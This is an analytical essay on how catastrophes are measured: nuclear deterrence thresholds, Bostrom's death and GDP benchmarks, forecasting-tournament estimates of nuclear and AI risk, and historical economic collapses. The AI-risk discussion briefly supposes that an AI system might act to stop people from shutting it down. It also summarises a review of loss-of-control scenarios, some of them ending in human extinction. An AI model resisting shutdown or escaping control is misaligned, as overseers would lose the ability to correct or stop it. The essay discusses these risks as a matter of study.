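Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, of the Hudson Institute, a defence think tank, quote Bundy but warn against relying on his view. They cite Harold Brown's argument that the losses an attacker will accept depend on what it hopes to gain, which implies that no fixed percentage can guarantee deterrence. They also found little evidence that Soviet strategists thought in terms of assured destruction.

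The Pentagon had a lower threshold for its own country. As Kaysen summarized it, the August 1963 draft treated 30 million American casualties, about 15 per cent of the US population at the time, as unacceptably high. Later that year, the requirement for Soviet deaths was twice that percentage. A reasonable argument for the difference is that a planner who wants to deter even a reckless enemy should threaten more damage than a sensible government would tolerate.

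McKinzie and colleagues revisited the question in 2001 with modern weapons and population data. They simulated attacks on Russian cities by a single submarine carrying 192 warheads of 475 kilotons each, and by 150 land-based missiles each carrying one 300-kiloton warhead. They concluded that a force of this size, less than 3 per cent of the US arsenal, could kill or injure more than 50 million of Russia's 152 million people, and that this should be enough to deter anyone.

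To compare these attacks with McNamara's, one has to allow for the size of the warheads. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the explosive yield, so analysts convert N warheads of Y megatons each into

equivalent megatons = N × Y^(2/3).

This gives about 117 for the submarine and 67 for the land-based missiles, far below the old knee at 400. The comparison is loose because Russia has fewer people than the Soviet Union had, and because the NRDC's casualties include the injured, while McNamara counted only deaths. The study is good evidence that the United States could meet McNamara's standard with far fewer weapons, but it takes the standard itself as given. Leitenberg (2026) notes that such calculations still depend on assumptions about how much damage would be catastrophic to a society.

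### How the percentages compare with Bostrom's

Like McNamara, Bostrom uses a share of people and a share of production, though the resemblance is not evidence that he borrowed the idea. McNamara required both kinds of damage, whereas Bostrom requires only one. Bostrom also sets a minimum duration for the loss of production, which McNamara did not, so a country that lost most of its factories and rebuilt them in five years would still have met McNamara's industrial test.

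McNamara and Bostrom also chose their numbers for different purposes. If McNamara set his percentages too low, he might fail to deter a war, and if he set them too high, he would waste money on missiles. If Bostrom's threshold is too low, people might give up freedoms unnecessarily, and if it is too high, they might stay exposed to terrible disasters. A percentage that suits one decision may not suit the other.

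The scale also differs. The 55 million deaths in the 1964 memo were less than 2 per cent of the world's population. Even the destruction of both superpowers might have fallen short of Bostrom's 15 per cent. The Pentagon estimated that with 1,000 Minutemen it would kill 160 million Soviet citizens under expected conditions, and McNamara's 1965 memo put American deaths from a Soviet first strike in 1970 at 130 to 135 million. Together, these deaths would have been about 8 per cent of the 3.7 billion people alive in 1970, not counting deaths in other countries or from any global famine that followed.

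## A tenth of humanity: death-toll thresholds and the 2022 forecasting tournament

The Pentagon counted deaths within one enemy country at a time, but researchers who study worldwide disasters often count deaths as a share of humanity. A common cutoff is one tenth, so a superpower war that killed 8 per cent of the world's people would narrowly miss it. Other researchers set the cutoff as low as several million deaths or as high as a quarter of humanity, now about two billion people.

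### From ten million deaths to a quarter of humanity

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) loosely define such risks as those that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They would count an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, even if it spared some region completely, but not an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. They left the thousandfold range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise cutoff. This was reasonable in a book introducing many kinds of danger, since nothing in it depended on whether a disaster with a million deaths qualified.

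Both of their examples equate one death with $1 million of damage, a rate they do not defend and that probably comes from choosing round numbers. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the financial cutoff is equivalent to less than a tenth of the death-toll cutoff.

Other people have since treated the upper example as a cutoff. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, or more. The book says that a disaster of this size qualifies but leaves open whether a smaller one would.

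Bostrom and Ćirković's list of past global catastrophes includes the two world wars, the 1918 influenza, the An Shi and Taiping rebellions and the Great Leap Forward famine in China, and "perhaps" the Belgian Congo. In the same introduction, they call a risk global in scope if it affects a large part of the human population. The Congo had only about 1 per cent of humanity, so it could hardly meet that definition, though it could qualify by its death toll.

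*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported how likely people at an Oxford conference thought various disasters were before 2100. For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, the median guesses were 25 per cent for a million dead, 10 per cent for a billion dead and 5 per cent for extinction. For superintelligent AI they were 10, 5 and 5 per cent, which would be consistent with respondents expecting any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. A billion people was then just under 15 per cent of humanity, close to the cutoff Bostrom later chose for devastation, though this may be a coincidence.

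The one-tenth convention goes back at least to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues), a report from two Oxford-linked research groups. Its definition, as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". A few months later, *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016), which Farquhar also co-wrote, used the same cutoff. It describes a disaster of this size as something the present generation has never experienced directly.

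According to estimates in a HuffPost article announcing the first report, the 1918 influenza killed up to one person in twenty, and the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer to one in six. A tenth falls between the worst pandemic of modern times and the worst in recorded history, which may be why it seemed a natural threshold. Figures such as 7 or 12 per cent also fall in that range, but a tenth is easier to remember.

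In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on worst-case climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues call a loss of 10 per cent of humanity "global decimation" and a loss of 25 per cent "global catastrophic". In both cases the disaster must also severely disrupt critical systems such as the food supply, and do so within years or decades. They meant the 10 per cent cutoff to mark a loss that has a precedent, and the 25 per cent cutoff to mark an unprecedented one. They admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary and offer them as rules of thumb. They use numbers because the usual definition of existential risk, a lasting loss of human potential, depends on values that society has yet to work out.

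The same words therefore describe quite different events. A war that killed 12 per cent of humanity would count as a global catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' definition, and as "decimation" under Kemp and colleagues' if it also wrecked the food supply, but it would fall just short of Bostrom's benchmark for deaths.

Recent work on AI risk has no agreed figure either. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the threshold at about 10 per cent of the global population, but they count everyone a disaster affects, not just the people it kills. A biological attack that killed five million people, or 0.06 per cent of humanity, would be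 catastrophic under Chin's definition if "several million" includes five million. Whether it met Grey and Segerie's threshold would depend on how many other people it harmed.

### A number of deaths or a share of humanity

A fixed number of deaths becomes easier to reach as the population grows. In 1350, a disease that killed one person in 500 would have killed fewer than a million people worldwide. Today it would kill over 16 million, more than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković count as a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. That toll also exceeds 10 million, but it is only about 0.2 per cent of humanity, roughly one fiftieth of a one-tenth cutoff.

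The case for a fixed number is that each death matters as much however many other people are alive. It would be odd if 400 million deaths no longer counted as a catastrophe because the population had doubled. The case for a share is that a society's ability to keep going depends more on the fraction of its people it loses than on the number. Losing 300 people can ruin a town of a thousand but would barely affect how a large city functions.

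A threshold set as a share of the population suits Bostrom's purpose better than a fixed death toll. The burden of a remedy such as mass surveillance grows with the number of people who live under it, so the harm it prevents should be measured against the same population. The cutoff of 10 million deaths is more useful to someone planning hospitals or vaccine stockpiles, who needs to know how many patients to expect.

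### What a death count leaves out

A disease that permanently disabled a billion people without killing anyone would add nothing to a death toll. Bostrom and Ćirković avoid this problem in principle, because they judge severity by how many people a disaster affects and how badly, and include harms that people survive. Kemp and colleagues also say that illness and cultural and economic losses need considering, but their cutoffs leave out illness and cultural loss.

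Grey and Segerie's count of people affected has the opposite problem. It sets no minimum level of harm per person, so it covers events much milder than the plagues and nuclear wars they give as examples. The 1918 influenza infected perhaps a third of humanity and easily passes their cutoff of a tenth, as they intend. But an ordinary global recession also affects more than a tenth of humanity.

Death counts also exclude births that never happen. Demographers have estimated that the famine of the Great Leap Forward caused about 30 million premature deaths and a similar number of lost or postponed births, so counting those births would roughly double the toll. Whether to count them is partly an ethical question about people who never come to exist. The question matters far more for extinction, where the missing births could outnumber the deaths many times over. Bostrom and Ćirković note that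 the answer largely determines how much worse extinction is than a disaster humanity survives.

A death toll also doesn't show who died or where. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, while Covid-19 mostly killed old people, so the same number of deaths meant many more years of life lost in 1918. Bostrom gives the example of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, who may have lost nine-tenths of their population in the century after 1492, though this was only about a tenth of humanity.

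### Which past disasters pass 1, 10 and 15 per cent

The table gives approximate ranges for four of the worst disasters on record. The ranges are very uncertain because nobody was counting for most of this history, and even the world's population in 1350 is an estimate.

| Disaster | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity | Passes 1%? | Passes 10%? | Passes 15%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
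| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 25–50 in Europe, perhaps 70 worldwide | 6–17% | Yes | Possibly | Only on high estimates |
| Collapse of the population of the Americas | 1492 to about 1600 | 35–70 | 7–15% | Yes | Probably | Only at the very top of the range |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 17–100 | 1–6% | Yes, barely on the lowest estimate | No | No |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 50–85 | 2–4% | Yes | No | No |

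Whether the Black Death killed a tenth of humanity depends on how many people died outside Europe. Deaths in Europe alone were about 6 to 12 per cent of humanity. The figure of one in six requires tens of millions more deaths in the Middle East and Asia, where the records are much sparser.

The range for the Americas assumes that 40 to 80 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population fell by nine-tenths. Some scholars have put the original population below 10 million and others above 100 million, so the true share could lie well outside the range in the table. War, enslavement and hunger also killed many of these people, often in combination with disease. The figures measure the fall in population, which reflects fewer births as well as deaths.

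The choice of time window strongly affects which disasters qualify. The losses in the Americas took more than a century, and the deadliest single epidemic there, in Mexico from 1545 to 1548, killed perhaps 5 to 15 million people, or 1 to 3 per cent of humanity. If at least a tenth of humanity must die within five years, the Black Death is the only disaster in the table that might qualify, since most of its European victims died between 1347 and 1351. The Plague of Justinian is another candidate, but it kept returning for two centuries, and some historians doubt that it killed anywhere near a tenth of humanity.

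Kemp and colleagues are probably right that humanity has lost 10 per cent of its population before, but this may have happened only once or twice, and not in the past four centuries. Events that kill more than 1 per cent are common enough for forecasters to calculate a rate. Williams, who wrote up the biological results of a large forecasting tournament, reports that participants most often put the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another by 2100 would be about 20 to 24 per cent. Most participants gave a lower probability for natural pathogens, apparently because they thought medicine and public health had reduced the danger.

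### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that Williams describes ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, recruited 169 people, 89 of whom were superforecasters. These were people who had made accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over horizons of a year or two. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

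The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a small surviving population is not biological extinction, so the tournament's definition is slightly looser than the ordinary meaning of the word.

With a five-year window, a hotter climate that killed an extra 830 million people evenly over fifty years would never count as a catastrophe, because only about 1 per cent of humanity would die of it in each five-year period.

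Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and scored them on those predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed their forecasts much after four months of discussion.

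The table shows the median forecasts for nuclear weapons, from the Forecasting Research Institute, and for AI, from a post the institute wrote with researcher Rose Hadshar. The last row uses nuclear experts' forecasts for nuclear weapons and AI experts' forecasts for AI.

| Forecasters and deadline | Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from nuclear weapons | Extinction from AI |
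| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts on each risk, by 2100 | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

### The ranking reverses

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then. Which technology they considered more dangerous therefore depends on the death-toll threshold. Their 2050 forecasts show the same reversal, but for 2030 they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause either outcome.

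The difference comes from the ratio of extinction probability to catastrophe probability. For superforecasters, this ratio is about 1 to 54 for nuclear weapons and about 1 to 6 for AI. These ratios are calculated from group medians, so they may not match any one person's views. Still, they suggest that superforecasters expected a nuclear catastrophe to leave survivors and saw a real chance that an AI catastrophe would not.

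The teams' written arguments help explain this. Many forecasters thought it would be hard for nuclear weapons to kill even 10 per cent of humanity without either hundreds of strikes on cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some ruled out terrorism as a cause because terrorists could not plausibly acquire hundreds of weapons. Extinction seemed much harder still, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets.

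Forecasters cited the remoteness of some populations as an obstacle for AI too. But they also described ways for AI to harm people everywhere, such as using up resources that humans need or making the environment unlivable for them. An AI system might also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. There is no comparable reason for a nuclear war to continue once the missiles are gone, which may be why the two risks diverge so much at the higher cutoff.

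The superforecasters' ranking of natural and engineered pathogens also reverses between catastrophe and extinction. In a separate survey after the tournament, they gave natural pathogens a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and engineered ones 0.8 per cent. For extinction, they gave engineered pathogens 0.01 per cent and natural ones 0.0018 per cent.

Experts on the two main technologies show a different pattern. AI experts gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, both higher than the nuclear experts' figures for nuclear weapons. But each group was judging its own subject, and people who think a danger is serious are more likely to specialize in it. The groups were also small, with about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts.

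### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The probabilities are shaky. Superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47 per cent, but their median for total extinction risk was 1 per cent. A factor of two is a large gap, though medians need not add up exactly and some of the difference could reflect dangers that nobody asked about. The experts' median for total extinction risk was 6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

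Wording can have a much bigger effect. A reader commenting on that announcement pointed out that when the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems right, though nobody had tested it. Different wording would probably shift the estimates for AI and nuclear weapons in the same direction, so the ranking of the two is likely to be more reliable than either number.

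The results also depend on who took part. Commenters on the same announcement point out that 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave AI only a 0.088 per cent chance of causing extinction, barely above the 0.074 per cent that superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear weapons. However, they also tended to give lower estimates for every other risk.

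All of these forecasts date from October 2022 or shortly after, before the release of ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the outcomes with the predictions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

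There is only weak evidence that the AI experts were also right about the danger. Someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve may still be right about whether it will kill people. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well were no more or less worried about the long run than those who did badly.

Faster AI progress could still change the ranking. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters were asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose more than fourfold, from 0.225 per cent (the figure for those who answered this survey) to 1 per cent. Their estimate for a catastrophe from AI would have to rise only 1.9-fold to overtake their estimate for nuclear weapons. AI would then lead at both cutoffs,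 unless the nuclear estimate had risen too.

The 2025 journal article reports the original forecasts rather than new ones. The institute has since run a smaller project on AI, in which it asked about a wider range of outcomes, including approximations of existential catastrophe. Counting survivors cannot identify every existential catastrophe, because people might survive but permanently lose control of their future.

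## World output as the measure: the Great Depression and the 50 per cent test

A disaster can leave most people alive but without much of what kept them fed, housed and healthy. Bostrom's economic benchmark, the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade, covers disasters of this kind. The world has never come close to it, but several countries have lost half of their output, and their histories give some idea of how severe the benchmark is.

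### What a fall in world GDP measures

GDP measures what people produce, not what they own. An earthquake that flattens a city lowers GDP only by the production that stops, and rebuilding then raises it. GDP also counts weapons production the same way as food production. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, found that British GDP per person rose slightly during both world wars while consumer spending per person fell by 17 per cent each time, with most of the difference going to the military.

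Bostrom does not say whether to measure the fall from the previous peak or from the level that output would otherwise have reached. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and people expect it to grow by 3 per cent a year. A disaster cuts it to $72 trillion, where it stays for twenty years. Output is then 40 per cent below its previous peak throughout, but by the end of the twenty years it is about 67 per cent below the level people had expected.

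| Years after the disaster | Actual output (trillions) | Expected output (trillions) | Loss against previous peak | Loss against trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $72 | $120 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | $72 | $148 | 40% | 51% |
| 10 | $72 | $161 | 40% | 55% |
| 20 | $72 | $217 | 40% | 67% |

This disaster never meets the 50 per cent test against the previous peak, but against trend the loss exceeds half from year 7 onwards, long enough to qualify. The trend is only a forecast, however. If people had expected growth of 1 per cent a year, the loss would have reached half only in year 19. Oddly, the output of a world that simply stopped growing would also fall below half of a 3 per cent trend after 24 years, although nothing had been destroyed.

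Bostrom's benchmark refers to total GDP, which can move in the opposite direction to GDP per person. The World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020) identifies 14 global recessions since 1870 by falls in world GDP per person. In the recessions of 1975, 1982 and 1991, for example, total output grew, but more slowly than the population.

Whether a disaster meets the 50 per cent test also depends on how national outputs are converted to a common currency. Economists can use market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower cost of living in poor countries. Rich countries produce nearly 60 per cent of world output at market rates but only about 40 per cent at purchasing power parity. A disaster that wiped out all production in rich countries and left the rest of the world unharmed would therefore meet the test only at market rates. Market rates also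 need to be held constant from year to year. In 2015, world GDP in current dollars fell by about 5 per cent, mainly because the dollar had strengthened, while real output grew.

### The Great Depression

*Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years* (Scott, 2020) gives the World Bank's estimate that the world economy shrank by 14.5 per cent from 1930 to 1932. Since the population was growing by about 1 per cent a year, output per person fell by closer to 17 per cent. Even compared with a trend of 3 per cent annual growth, output in 1932 was only about 22 per cent lower. At the height of the Depression, about 85 per cent of countries were in recession.

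The slump was much worse in some countries than in others. Crafts (2013), in *What Does the 1930s' Experience Tell Us about the Future*, puts the average fall in output in industrialized countries at almost 17 per cent, with more than 25 per cent in Germany and the United States and about 6 per cent in Britain. The Bank for International Settlements (2015), in *The Great Depression*, found a median fall of only about 7 per cent across 15 countries between 1929 and 1933. The two figures differ partly because a few very large falls raise an average but not a median, and because some countries had begun to recover by 1933.

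Industrialized countries as a group regained their 1929 output in 1936. By 1938, median output per head in the BIS's sample was 12 per cent above its 1929 level, but output per head in the United States was still 11 per cent below. *The global impact of the great depression*, which combines more than 1,200 monthly data series from 30 countries, suggests that the world recovered more slowly after 1931 than much-cited figures from the time indicate.

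World output fell less than a third as far in the Depression as Bostrom's benchmark requires, and it regained its old peak within seven years. The Depression still put a quarter of American workers out of a job. Crafts notes that long, deep slumps also helped extremist parties, although much depended on a country's electoral system and democratic traditions. If the Depression helped to bring the Nazis to power, its worst consequence was a war, and GDP counts the weapons made for that war as output.

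### Countries that lost half of their output

Barro and Ursúa defined an economic disaster as a fall in GDP per person of at least 10 per cent from peak to trough. They wanted to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets, so they only needed a cutoff that captured slumps bad enough to frighten investors. They found 152 disasters in 36 countries between 1870 and 2006, with an average fall of 21 per cent and an average length of about three and a half years. In an earlier study, Barro had found 60, using a cutoff of 15 per cent and somewhat different data.

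Eight countries lost half or more of their GDP per person, all of them during or just after the Second World War. The table lists them, along with Belgium and France, where consumer spending more than halved but GDP did not.

| Country | Fall in GDP per person | Fall in consumer spending per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 74% | 41% |
| Greece | 66% | 64% |
| Taiwan | 66% | 68% |
| Austria | 59% | 44% |
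| Philippines | 57% | No figure |
| Indonesia | 54% | No figure |
| Netherlands | 52% | 55% |
| Japan | 50% | 64% |
| Belgium | 45% | 53% |
| France | 41% | 58% |

These may not be the only cases. Barro and Ursúa left Malaysia and Singapore out of their main analysis because there are no reliable figures for the war years, when output almost certainly collapsed. A worldwide disaster would create the same problem on a larger scale, because its victims would include people who compile these figures.

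Most people would call these countries devastated. Greece had a famine that may have killed 300,000 people, about 4 per cent of its population, and much of urban Germany and Japan was rubble. But none of the eight seems to have stayed below half its former output for a decade. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, West Germany's output was back above half its wartime peak by about 1949, and both West Germany and Japan passed their old peaks in the mid-1950s. A country can therefore be in ruins without meeting the duration required by Bostrom's benchmark.

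These recoveries may be a poor guide to how the world would recover. Germany and Japan still had skilled workers and could trade with and borrow from an undamaged United States. If output halved everywhere, no rich, undamaged country would be left to help.

Recovery also looks much slower when output is measured against its earlier trend. *Recovery from economic disasters* (2023) examines 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries, and another 204 since the Second World War. On average, the loss of output rises above 26 per cent in the first few years, stays above 20 per cent for as long as twenty years, and takes more than fifty years to disappear. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, estimates that consumption falls by about 30 per cent over six years in a typical disaster, and that only about half of this is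 later reversed. The United States is a rare exception. Barro and Ursúa point out that a straight line drawn through its GDP before 1914, on a logarithmic scale, also fits the data after 1950.

Counting only lasting losses removes many disasters from the list. When Barro and Ursúa smoothed out short-lived swings in GDP, the number of disasters fell from 152 to 70, with the cutoff still at 10 per cent.

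### When output and deaths diverge

The Second World War killed between 2 and 4 per cent of humanity, yet the World Bank lists no global recession between 1939 and 1944. World output fell by 13.8 per cent in 1945 and 1946, almost as much as in the Depression, so by this measure the end of the war was worse than most of the war itself. The World Bank attributes the sharp drop in 1946 to the return to a peacetime economy.

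Plagues show the difference more clearly. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans. Land and buildings survived, so each remaining worker had more of both to work with, and employers had to compete for labour. In England, real wages roughly doubled over the following century, although high prices delayed the gains.

Suppose a disease kills 30 per cent of humanity and total output falls by 25 per cent. Output per person then rises by 7 per cent, because 0.75 ÷ 0.70 is about 1.07, so anyone who used GDP per person alone would record the disease as an improvement. Total GDP falls, but by only half of the 50 per cent that Bostrom's economic benchmark requires, while the deaths are twice his 15 per cent benchmark for mortality. Bostrom therefore has good reason to use both benchmarks.

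The 1918 influenza is a less clear case. Martin and Pindyck write in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020) that it had a minimal effect on GDP and on the consumption of survivors. Barro and Ursúa suspect that the pandemic contributed to the slumps around 1921. Either way, economic figures would be a poor guide to how many people died.

### The price of a death

If Bostrom's two benchmarks are equally bad, they imply an exchange rate between output and lives. Let Y be world output per year and N the world's population. Half of output for ten years, divided by 15 per cent of humanity, is

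(0.5 × Y × 10) ÷ (0.15 × N) ≈ 33 × Y/N.

One death is therefore worth about 33 years of average output per person. With world output at roughly $120 trillion and a population of 8.3 billion, that comes to about $480,000. The same calculation for 2019, when Bostrom's paper appeared, gives about $380,000. At purchasing power parity, current world output is closer to $210 trillion, which raises the $480,000 to about $840,000.

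This takes both benchmarks at their minimum and values every death equally. It also ignores growth and discounting, and assumes that twice the loss is twice as bad.

Governments usually put a much higher price on a death. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $970 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $9.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends this value, which Martin and Pindyck converted into 2017 dollars. Because Americans are richer than the average person, it is fairer to compare this figure with the $480,000 in years of output per person. It equals about 160 years of US output per person, nearly five times the 33 years that Bostrom's benchmarks imply. Even a low estimate of $3 to $4 million, which economists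 derived from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist, equals at least 50 years.

Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate that Americans would pay $447,000 to escape certain death, which is very close to Bostrom's implied rate, though probably by coincidence. People can't pay more than they have or can borrow, so the figure reflects their means more than how bad their deaths would be. The same researchers put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million.

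Martin and Pindyck also convert deaths into lost consumption directly. Let φ be the share of people who die, s the value of a statistical life as a multiple of lifetime consumption, and η a measure of how sharply each further cut in consumption hurts. The deaths are then as bad as a lasting fall in everyone's consumption of

1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η)).

They take s to be about 7, the average of published estimates. With η at 2, losing 15 per cent of humanity is as bad as a 51 per cent fall in consumption. These figures are close to Bostrom's pairing, but the fall in their formula has to last as long as the loss of life does, whereas his need last only a little over ten years.

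Their model can be adapted to allow for this. They treat a lifetime's consumption as 40 years' worth, so the deaths are equivalent to losing 42 years of average consumption (0.15 × 7 × 40) for every person in the original population. The loss from halving consumption for ten years depends on η, which economists usually put between 2 and 5. The last column of the table shows what share of humanity would have to die for the deaths to be as bad as that halving.

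| η | Cost of a year at half consumption (in years of consumption) | Cost of ten such years | Equally bad share of humanity killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 23 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 38 | 13.4% |

The economic benchmark is milder in every row, though only slightly in the bottom row, so it is in effect the threshold for every event. With η at 2, Bostrom's definition would therefore include a disaster that killed 3.6 per cent of humanity, or about 300 million people. The Second World War might then qualify, on the higher estimates of its death toll. Bostrom presumably did not intend this, since his stated benchmark for deaths is about four times as high.

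The calculation probably understates how bad a decade at half output would be, because it leaves out the people who would die of hunger or for lack of medical care. With η at 2, the two benchmarks would be equally bad if the economic collapse also killed about 11 per cent of humanity. The harm would also depend heavily on who lost the output, because halving the income of someone who spends most of it on food is much more dangerous than halving a millionaire's.

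Using the value of a statistical life is also a problem for losses this large. Martin and Pindyck warn that multiplying it by a country's population can give more than the country's total projected GDP for the next 40 years. They think it suits a pandemic in which each person faces a small risk of death. A 15 per cent risk is not small, so the 42-year figure is a rough guide at best.

### Loss of control over AI, in dollars

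Some AI researchers use money to measure severity even when the harm is mostly to people. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to sort scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

They define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and use economic damage as a proxy for it. The scale is logarithmic. For damage of D dollars,

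severity = 100 × log₁₀(D) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

The severity scale runs from 0, for one dollar of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. A second axis shows persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately and used the same dollar figure for both axes, so the persistence axis adds no information.

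Stix and colleagues set their threshold for loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They call milder events "deviations". They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. At $480,000 per death, $1.4 billion is equivalent to about 2,900 deaths. It is also only about 0.001 per cent of a year's world output, so an event well above their threshold can still be far below anything Bostrom would call devastation.

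Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the middle category, "bounded" loss of control, where people can eventually contain the damage. The other four end in human extinction and score about 100. A decade at half of world output, Bostrom's economic benchmark, would cost about $600 trillion and also score 100, so the scale cannot distinguish it from extinction.

Stix and colleagues accept that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy, and suggest measures of health or wellbeing might work instead. The problem at the top of their scale comes largely from the dollar value placed on a life. $550 trillion spread over 8.3 billion people is about $66,000 each, or less than five years of average output.

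## Existential catastrophe: loss of humanity's long-run potential

Death tolls and economic losses mostly measure what a disaster does to the people alive at the time, so they leave out most of what would be lost in extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the larger one 83 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end a history that might continue for another billion years. He believed most people would take the opposite view.

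*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a rough estimate of how many people could live in the future. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive now. An event that destroys most of this future is an existential catastrophe, even if it leaves many people alive. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the loss.

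### From extinction to lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) originally defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted these risks with "endurable" ones, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover. The words "permanently" and "drastically" serve as the cutoff, but he did not quantify either.

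His 2012 paper made two changes. Extinction now has to be premature, and the potential at stake is for "desirable" development. Bostrom also introduced the idea of technological maturity, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. He used it to sort existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
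- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses without recovering, keeps collapsing, or stops progressing.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and cannot put this right. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

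"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so our descendants evolving into another species would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about what is valuable, while identifying extinction or stagnation does not. Bostrom accepts that some cases of extinction or stagnation might not be bad, all things considered.

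The 2012 paper also contains an early version of the urn. Bostrom illustrates existential catastrophe with a black ball, which represents an easily made invention that causes extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. In 2019 he lowered the threshold to the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but kept existential catastrophe as the threshold for the stricter version of his hypothesis.

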